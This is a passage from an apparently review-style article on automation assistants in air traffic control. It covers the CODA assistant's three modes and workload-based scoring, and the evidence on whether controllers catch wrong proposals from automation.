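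The CODA project, by contrast, adjusts how much the assistant does. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe an assistant for routine tasks such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, the number that identifies it on radar. It has three modes:

- Manual: the assistant monitors the situation and informs the controller.
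- Proactive-Light: it recommends taking over a task, and the controller has to approve.
- Proactive-Strong: it starts taking over the task and notifies the controller, who has a short time to veto this.

The mode depends on traffic, task load and the controller's mental state. Software estimates mental state from measurements that may include brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. Each factor gets a value from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for the present and another for the near future, and a high value for mental state means that the controller needs more support. The software then calculates a score for each factor:

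score = *w*<sub>c</sub> × current value + *w*<sub>p</sub> × predicted value

The weights *w*<sub>c</sub> and *w*<sub>p</sub> add up to 1, and the overall score is the highest of the three scores. Suppose both weights are 0.5, traffic is medium now (2) and about to become heavy (3), and the other two scores are lower. The overall score is then 2.5. If the thresholds are 2.2 for Proactive-Light and 2.8 for Proactive-Strong, the assistant enters Proactive-Light and starts recommending tasks to take over before traffic peaks.

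The assistant changes mode only after the score has stayed above a threshold for a minimum time, and separate thresholds for changing back keep it from switching constantly. It can't enter Proactive-Strong mode if the estimate of mental state is missing or unreliable. The design also lets the assistant report which factor caused a change.

CODA's assistant wouldn't propose the turn for B, because its designers excluded detecting conflicts, resolving them and keeping aircraft apart from its tasks. It also leaves any flight in a suspected conflict to the controller. But by taking over routine tasks, it might give a busy controller the half-minute needed to check another aid's proposal. Using workload measurements this way is probably more promising than using them to shorten the explanation of a risky turn. A drawback of Proactive-Strong is that a controller who is too busy to notice the notification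 also won't use the veto.

Veyrié and colleagues drew on workshops with expert controllers to develop the rules and the interface, so they have evidence about what controllers might find acceptable. In this paper, they neither test whether the assistant improves performance nor validate the estimates of mental state. They cite separate work on the estimates and another paper with preliminary results from simulations with people.

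### Do controllers catch the errors?

We know something about what controllers say they want and a little about what they accept, but these studies barely tested whether explanations help them reject bad advice.

In some of the TAPAS simulations, the system acted on its own and the researchers made it malfunction. The controllers noticed in every run and took over. This is encouraging, but Valle and colleagues expected it from well-trained people, and they don't say how many controllers or runs there were. They also didn't compare controllers who had explanations with controllers who had none. The participants worried that years of monitoring would erode the skills they needed to take over.

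In an earlier simulation by de Rooij's team, six controllers could hand individual flights over to automation. They seemed to pay less attention to the flights they had handed over, which would make it harder to notice a conflict between an automated flight and one they still controlled.

A proper test would be hard to run. Suppose 20 controllers each judge 40 proposals with an explanation and 40 without, and four in each set are wrong, for a total of 80 wrong proposals per display. If controllers caught 60% of them without the explanation and 75% with it, the difference would be only about twice its standard error, even if every decision were independent. A study of this size would miss a real improvement of 15 percentage points about half the time. Even that study would need nearly twice as many experts as the Toulouse study, and Cartocci and colleagues point out that controllers are notoriously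 difficult to recruit.

The choice of errors would matter as much as the number. If all the wrong proposals looked strange, controllers might reject them with or without an explanation. Some wrong proposals should match the turn the controller would have chosen anyway, because seven of Fennedy's eight controllers saw no need for an explanation in that situation.
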